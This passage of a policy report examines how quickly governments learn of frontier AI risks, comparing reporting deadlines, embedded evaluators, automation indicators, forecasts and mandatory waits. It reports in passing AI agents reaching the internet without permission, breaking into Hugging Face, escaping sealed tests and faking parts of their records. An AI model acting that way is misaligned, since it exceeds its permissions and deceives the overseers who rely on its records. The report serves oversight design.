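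The next table applies three triggers to events from 2026. The trigger in the last column is a hypothetical list, agreed in advance like those at nuclear plants, that includes escapes from sealed tests and the capability levels companies already use. The judgements are ours, except where the state has given its own.

| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's proposal | Agreed list of signs and levels |
|---|---|---|---|
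| Agents reach the internet without permission, late May | Probably not | Perhaps | Yes |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, July | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI can't rule out that GPT-6 Astra has "Critical" hacking ability, August | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Models find weaknesses in internet cryptography | No | Probably not | Only if the list covers cryptography |

OpenAI's proposal would fix the problem that embarrassed the company in July, but it would do much less about capability jumps. The proposal is meant to detect bad conduct, and a model can become far more capable while behaving well.

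GPT-6 Astra shows how an early trigger can beat a short window. If OpenAI's first conclusion, on 6 August, had started a leisurely 15-day clock, officials would have had a report by 21 August, 13 days before release. A 24-hour clock that started only with the confirmed finding in September would have given them one day. (Because OpenAI announced its first conclusion promptly, nobody had to wait for either.)

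Reporting triggered by an agreed list is easier for an AI developer to delay than for a nuclear plant, because the developer chooses which tests to run and when, while a plant can't easily switch off its instruments. A company may put off a test if a high score would create paperwork. The trigger would therefore need a minimum testing schedule, and the list would still miss abilities that nobody had thought to include.

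### Would officials drown in false alarms?

A wider trigger and a shorter window would bring in more false alarms. Suppose an office can review ten reports a week and a new rule brings in twelve. After 13 weeks, 26 reports are waiting, and a new one waits about 18 days for review, which is longer than the 12 days California would gain by cutting its window to 72 hours.

Experience with drug regulation suggests that the worry is reasonable. The FDA tightened its definitions in 2010, partly to stop companies sending reports that didn't help anyone judge a drug's safety. FDA staff later examined 160 expedited reports sent to the agency's cancer-drug office in 2015 and found only 22 informative (Jarow et al., 2016, *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*). Companies had good reason to over-report, since they could get into trouble for failing to report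 but rarely for reporting too much.

Banking regulators narrowed their rule before it took effect. Their first draft counted the 36 hours from when a bank believed "in good faith" that an incident had occurred. After banks objected, the final version counted from when the bank had "determined" that one had occurred. The change probably reduced false alarms but also let banks take longer to decide.

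The numbers in AI are much smaller so far. California's governor has cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their tests. Even 100 reports a year would be about two a week, which a small, competent team could read. There would be too many to read only if the rule required a report for every alert from automated monitoring, so a trigger should name rare, easily recognised events, such as a model getting out of a sealed test environment.

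### Early reports are thin, and they cost something

An early report may contain little detail, like the one OpenAI could have made on 5 July. The usual solution is to require a short notice first and an explanation later. The EU Code already does this, and California, which currently allows follow-up reports, could require them.

Staged reports depend on evidence surviving until investigators arrive. One of the Code's recitals warns that relevant information is often scattered and systems may overwrite it before a company learns of an incident. Companies therefore need to keep records before anything goes wrong. They also need to store them where the models can't edit them, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of their records.

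Reporting takes engineers away from fixing the problem. OpenAI has complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from stronger security for training and testing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Such security is much more expensive than a first notice. If each notice took two people one day, which is a generous guess, the 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October would have taken 38 working days in total, or under two months of one person's time.

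The cost objection is stronger against continuous monitoring. OpenAI's system uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could protect large developers from smaller competitors, though he thought the safeguards might be necessary anyway. SB 53's incident-reporting duties apply to every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold, so lawmakers could reasonably keep the reporting requirement for all of them and limit the monitoring requirement to large companies.

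Leaks are harder to deal with. A report about an unfixed flaw is useful to attackers, and every extra agency that receives it is another place it could leak from. The first notice can leave out technical details and give officials a secure way to ask for them. Public-records exemptions like California's help keep reports from journalists and competitors, but they don't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them.

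Companies also fear that a report will be used against them. The EU Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The federal law on critical infrastructure goes further and bars governments from basing enforcement action on information they obtained solely through a report to CISA. SB 53's reporting section has neither protection. After the November lawsuit, a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to wait before deciding that it had "discovered" an incident. A narrow protection for prompt reports would reduce the incentive to delay, and the state could still sue on evidence it found elsewhere.

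Employees can sometimes warn officials when their company hasn't. SB 53 protects them, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The full protections cover employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintained test servers and happened to see an agent on the open internet might not qualify.

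### When are a few days worth having?

The argument for a short deadline is strongest when an AI model finds a software flaw that several companies share. Other companies can install a fix or switch off the affected service within hours, so each day saved gives attackers one less day to use the flaw against them. A 72-hour deadline is clearly better than a 15-day one here, because officials only need to pass on a warning, which they can do without understanding the model.

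Even a 24-hour deadline may be too slow to prevent stolen model weights from being copied. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy that much in a little over two hours. Barnett, whose employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours strict limits on AI development, argues that nobody could then reliably verify that every copy had been deleted. A thief might need only a few chips to run a model that took tens of thousands to train. A prompt report of the theft could still help defenders prepare for attacks, but only a report triggered earlier, such as by a failed security test, could help prevent the theft.

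A shorter deadline makes no difference for a new capability with no associated incident until the law requires that capability to be reported. It also helps only if the recipient is ready to read reports promptly. If an office checks its portal only on Mondays, it will read a report that arrives on Tuesday no sooner than one that arrives on Friday.

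## Could continuous access or mandatory waits do better than deadlines?

Continuous access and mandatory waits could both do better than deadlines, but the versions that exist today mostly don't. Evaluators working inside a company can see test results weeks before a filing is due, but their agreements don't appear to require them to tell any government. A mandatory wait would delay the developer's next step until officials had caught up. No American law requires one, and Anthropic's voluntary version lasts only 14 days.

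Regular indicators of research automation and forecasts of new capabilities would cost companies less, and some companies already produce both.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works in a developer's offices and uses some of its internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use, which a tester who receives only the model can't check.

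In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November.

| Evaluator | Company | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six staff | Anthropic | Internal tools, much as the company's own risk staff have | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require redactions in set categories, and it decides what falls within them |
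| Apollo Research, six staff | OpenAI | Selected models, training records and monitoring data, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce | OpenAI | A handful of models and some internal tests of their behaviour, for six weeks from early December | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
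| METR | OpenAI | Snapshots and records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Most findings go to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish some |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the voluntary agreements but argues that they fall short of that promise. The evaluators partly agree. Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

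### Do governments learn anything sooner?

So far there is little sign that continuous access or mandatory waits do better than deadlines. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's 11-week study of research speed at Anthropic. The team examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published the study on 5 November, together with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

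In that review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anyone who relied on the publication learned this 113 days later, only slightly less than the 118 days estimated earlier for a quarterly filing. Anthropic or METR may have told officials sooner in private.

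A House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the parts of METR's report that the company had redacted. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied a week later that the company could not share them, even with the committee, because they were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

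The access did give outsiders better information. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic also said it was plausible that the pace had more than doubled. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, which was just under two, but left out this uncertainty. A regulator reading the public version would have been too confident that the pace had not doubled.

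Anthropic has compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners. In the United States, bank examiners work for the regulator, so the government learns what they find. METR is a nonprofit, so its findings don't automatically reach the government, which accounts for most of the remaining delay. If evaluators saw each result as it came in and had to alert officials within three days, nobody would have to wait for a filing date or a finished report, and the total delay would fall from 118 days to 62. If they could also run their own tests every month, it would fall to about 32 days. The alerts could be confidential to protect the company's trade secrets.

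Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish which requests the company refused. But it needs OpenAI's agreement for the larger assessment it hopes to run in 2027, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

A legal right of entry would remove much of that pressure. Chan and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider requiring embedded auditors at some companies, and cite nuclear and banking supervision as models. By 15 December, Anthropic plans to propose ways governments could support embedded evaluators, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The proposal should cover funding, access and independence.

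### Regular figures on research automation

A government could also ask companies for a few figures every month. Chan and colleagues, who include staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, propose standard indicators that companies would report to governments and outside auditors. Part of their list draws on *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper by Chan and four colleagues. Examples include:

- the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce
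- the pace of improvement in algorithmic efficiency
- how the company divides research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI workers
- incidents that involve internal AI systems, and how the company decides to use those systems more widely

The spending figures would help researchers estimate r, the returns to research effort, which they now have to work out from sparse historical data.

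Companies already publish some of this. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. OpenAI counts the research tasks its agents complete without help. Google has said only that its staff use AI, to different degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. These statements aren't enough to rank the three companies or to tell whether one has suddenly pulled ahead.

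The percentage of research work done by AI also becomes misleading as it approaches 100. If people still do 2 per cent of the work at their old speed, research can be at most 50 times as fast as before, and if they do 1 per cent, the limit is 100 times. A rise from 98 to 99 per cent looks trivial but doubles the possible speed-up, so companies should report how much work people still do.

Better measurement would reveal an acceleration somewhat sooner. Officials would need about ten months to tell the accelerating case from the steady one with a 50 per cent error in measuring software quality, and about seven months with a 10 per cent error. Current estimates are far less precise than that. Lorica reports that METR's figure for the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

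Sarma and colleagues call sharing these figures a collective action problem, since a company that shares them when others don't may help its competitors or attract regulators' attention. They suggest that companies agree on common measures, possibly with the government's help. They also want several indicators tracked in real time, because annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s.

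Even perfect figures on research automation would not reveal some jumps in capability. For example, a model could become far better at designing viruses while AI's share of the company's research stayed flat. These figures are most useful as a warning that every other kind of report is about to go out of date faster.

### Forecasts that arrive before the capability

A correct forecast can reach officials before a capability exists, which no report on an existing model can do. The EU Code already requires companies to forecast when they will pass their next risk tier and to include a six-month development outlook in each Model Report.

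These forecasts will be least reliable when officials most need them, such as when a company expects software quality to keep doubling every 4.5 months but progress follows the accelerating case instead.

| Improvement needed to reach the next tier | Company's forecast | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | Month 9 | Month 8 |
| Sixteenfold | Month 18 | Between months 12 and 13 |

The forecast is off by only a month for the nearer tier but by more than five for the more distant one, so a company that updated its forecast once a year could cross the more distant tier with barely any warning. Quarterly updates would fix much of this. But they wouldn't make the six-month outlook useful if progress became ten times as fast, because six months would then hold five years of progress at today's pace, and officials would learn very little from a high-level description of that much work.

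Companies have also made poor forecasts. For example, Anthropic misjudged how long rivals would need to match Mythos Preview's hacking skills.

Officials can still use a rough forecast if they decide beforehand what they will do in response. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, with concrete triggers for rethinking plans. For example, an agency could start building a harder test when a forecast gives a 25 per cent chance that a model will pass the next hacking tier within six months. If such forecasts were well calibrated, the agency would start too early three times out of four. That would waste some staff time, but building the test after the model arrives could leave the agency months behind.

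### How long a wait would officials need?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. White calls this a "speed limit on recursive self-improvement" that would keep people involved in AI development. It is narrower than a pause, which Amodei opposes, because the company could presumably still sell the new model and continue research with its older ones.

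Companies already have milder versions. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from most staff for 24 hours, and OpenAI now reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use. In early December, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had begun making its staff wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research. Anthropic had also postponed its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027.

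Fourteen days is short compared with the time a serious evaluation takes. A 14-day wait starting at OpenAI's first announcement about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability would have ended 11 days before the firm result. The next table compares Amodei's range with work that companies and evaluators have done. For the quarterly filing, it assumes that the developer has its results when the wait begins and that the report takes two weeks to prepare.

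| Work | Time taken | Finished within 60 days? | Within 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI confirms Astra's hacking ability | 25 days | Yes | Yes |
| METR studies research speed at Anthropic | 77 days | No | Yes |
| UK institute publishes Astra's results on its hardest test, counted from the model's unveiling | 89 days | No | Only just |
| The next quarterly filing reaches the state | 14 to 105 days | About half the time | About five times in six |

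Officials also need time to read a filing. If that takes another 14 days, they would understand it before the wait ended only about a third of the time with a 60-day wait, and about two thirds of the time with a 90-day wait. A wait therefore works poorly with quarterly filings. If the developer instead had to report within 15 days of the start of the wait, officials would have at least 31 days left to act under a 60-day wait and at least 61 under a 90-day wait.

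Anthropic, for example, opened Mythos Preview for internal use on 24 February and published its system card on 7 April. A 60-day wait starting on 24 February would have ended on 25 April, so anyone in government could have had 18 days with the card before Anthropic could use the model to help build its successor.

Time alone wouldn't have been enough, though, because Anthropic discovered the model's most worrying behaviour only when staff were using it under monitoring. If a company left a model unused for 90 days, it might learn little more than it knew on the first day. The rule would have to allow monitored trials during the wait while keeping the model's work out of the next training run. Embedded evaluators would need to enforce that distinction, since outsiders can't see what a company's internal models are doing.

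### What would a wait slow down?

A mandatory wait sets a minimum length for each round of the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. If training runs take three months, a developer can complete about five in the 17 months that a tenfold speed-up takes in the accelerating case. A 60-day wait before each new run would cut that to three, and a 90-day wait to two. The real effect would be smaller, because a developer could start the next run with help from an older model. If that older model could already do most of the research, the wait might hardly slow progress.

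The company could also make each round bigger. Chan and colleagues mention limiting how far capabilities may rise within a given period, which would address this directly. Such a limit needs an agreed measure of capability, and no existing index was built to support a legal limit.

The phrase "much stronger" would also create a loophole, because a company could improve a model in small steps and argue that no single step qualified. Ten successive upgrades of 10 per cent each make a model about 2.6 times as good. Lawmakers could close this loophole by requiring each version to be compared with the last one that officials had reviewed.

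### The argument over pacing laws

The idea has support inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

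Those who agree on a slowdown still haven't agreed on a law. Amodei's November plan includes outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress a few weeks earlier didn't go as far. TNW's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

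The court test would work badly with the delays described above, because officials would have to learn of the capability, understand it and prepare a case while the developer kept using the model. A mandatory wait, by default, keeps the model from being used for research during that time. The Senate bill that Kwon and Casper reviewed wouldn't help with internal models either, since its ban on deployment applies only once a model leaves the developer's custody.

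The leaked draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. If a federal law overrode California's and New York's reporting duties without replacing them, officials could get less information than they do now.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The charge fits the plan's risk assessments and outside testing better than its wait for much stronger models. Assessments and testing have fixed costs that would burden a small company more than Anthropic. The wait would mainly delay whoever is ahead, giving competitors time to catch up. But if lawmakers compared each company's new model only with its own last one, every company would have to wait and the leaders would stay ahead.

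Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed pacing powers to slow every company except one it favours. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make that harder. A fixed-length wait that starts automatically would also help, because officials would have less discretion to abuse.

The worry about China is harder to answer. President Trump said in November that guardrails were acceptable if they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). A paper that Chan and colleagues cite estimates that open models lag the best closed ones by four months, and the strongest open models are Chinese. If American companies made no progress during a 60-to-90-day wait, they would lose between half and three quarters of that lead, and they would lose all of it after two waits in a row.

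Those figures exaggerate the loss, because American companies would keep buying chips, selling products and doing research with their existing models. Chinese companies that learn from released American models would also have less to learn from if those models came out later. Still, Barnett argues that a country slowing down alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint of almost any kind requires international verification. The employees' letter calls for an international effort for much the same reason. Without an agreement, the United States might manage one short wait, but probably not a wait for every generation of models.

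### Which option works at which pace?

Embedded evaluators are enough if they must alert officials and progress stays below about two and a half times today's pace. The next table uses the earlier five-month limit on how far officials can fall behind on hacking. Its first row adds 14 days for officials to understand what METR published in November.

| Arrangement | Total delay | Highest useful pace |
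|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who only publish, as METR did | 127 days | 1.2 times today's |
| Quarterly filing | 118 days | 1.3 times |
| Evaluators who must alert officials within three days | 62 days | 2.5 times |
| The same, with their own monthly tests | 32 days | 4.8 times |

Forecasts work at any of these speeds but fail when the speed changes. Monthly indicators are most useful for detecting such a change. Above roughly five times today's pace, officials would fall too far behind even if evaluators tested every month. A mandatory wait is the only one of the four options that slows the models down, since the other three try to make officials faster.

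At today's pace, a mandatory wait would delay each new generation of models from helping with research by two or three months, even though a phone call from an evaluator could give officials enough warning. It would make more sense to pass the law now but have the wait take effect only once the indicators showed that progress had exceeded an agreed speed, such as two and a half times today's.

Lawmakers who waited until then to write the rule would have very little time. In the accelerating case, progress speeds up from two and a half times its starting pace to ten times in less than six months. California took about four months just to publish proposals after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in.
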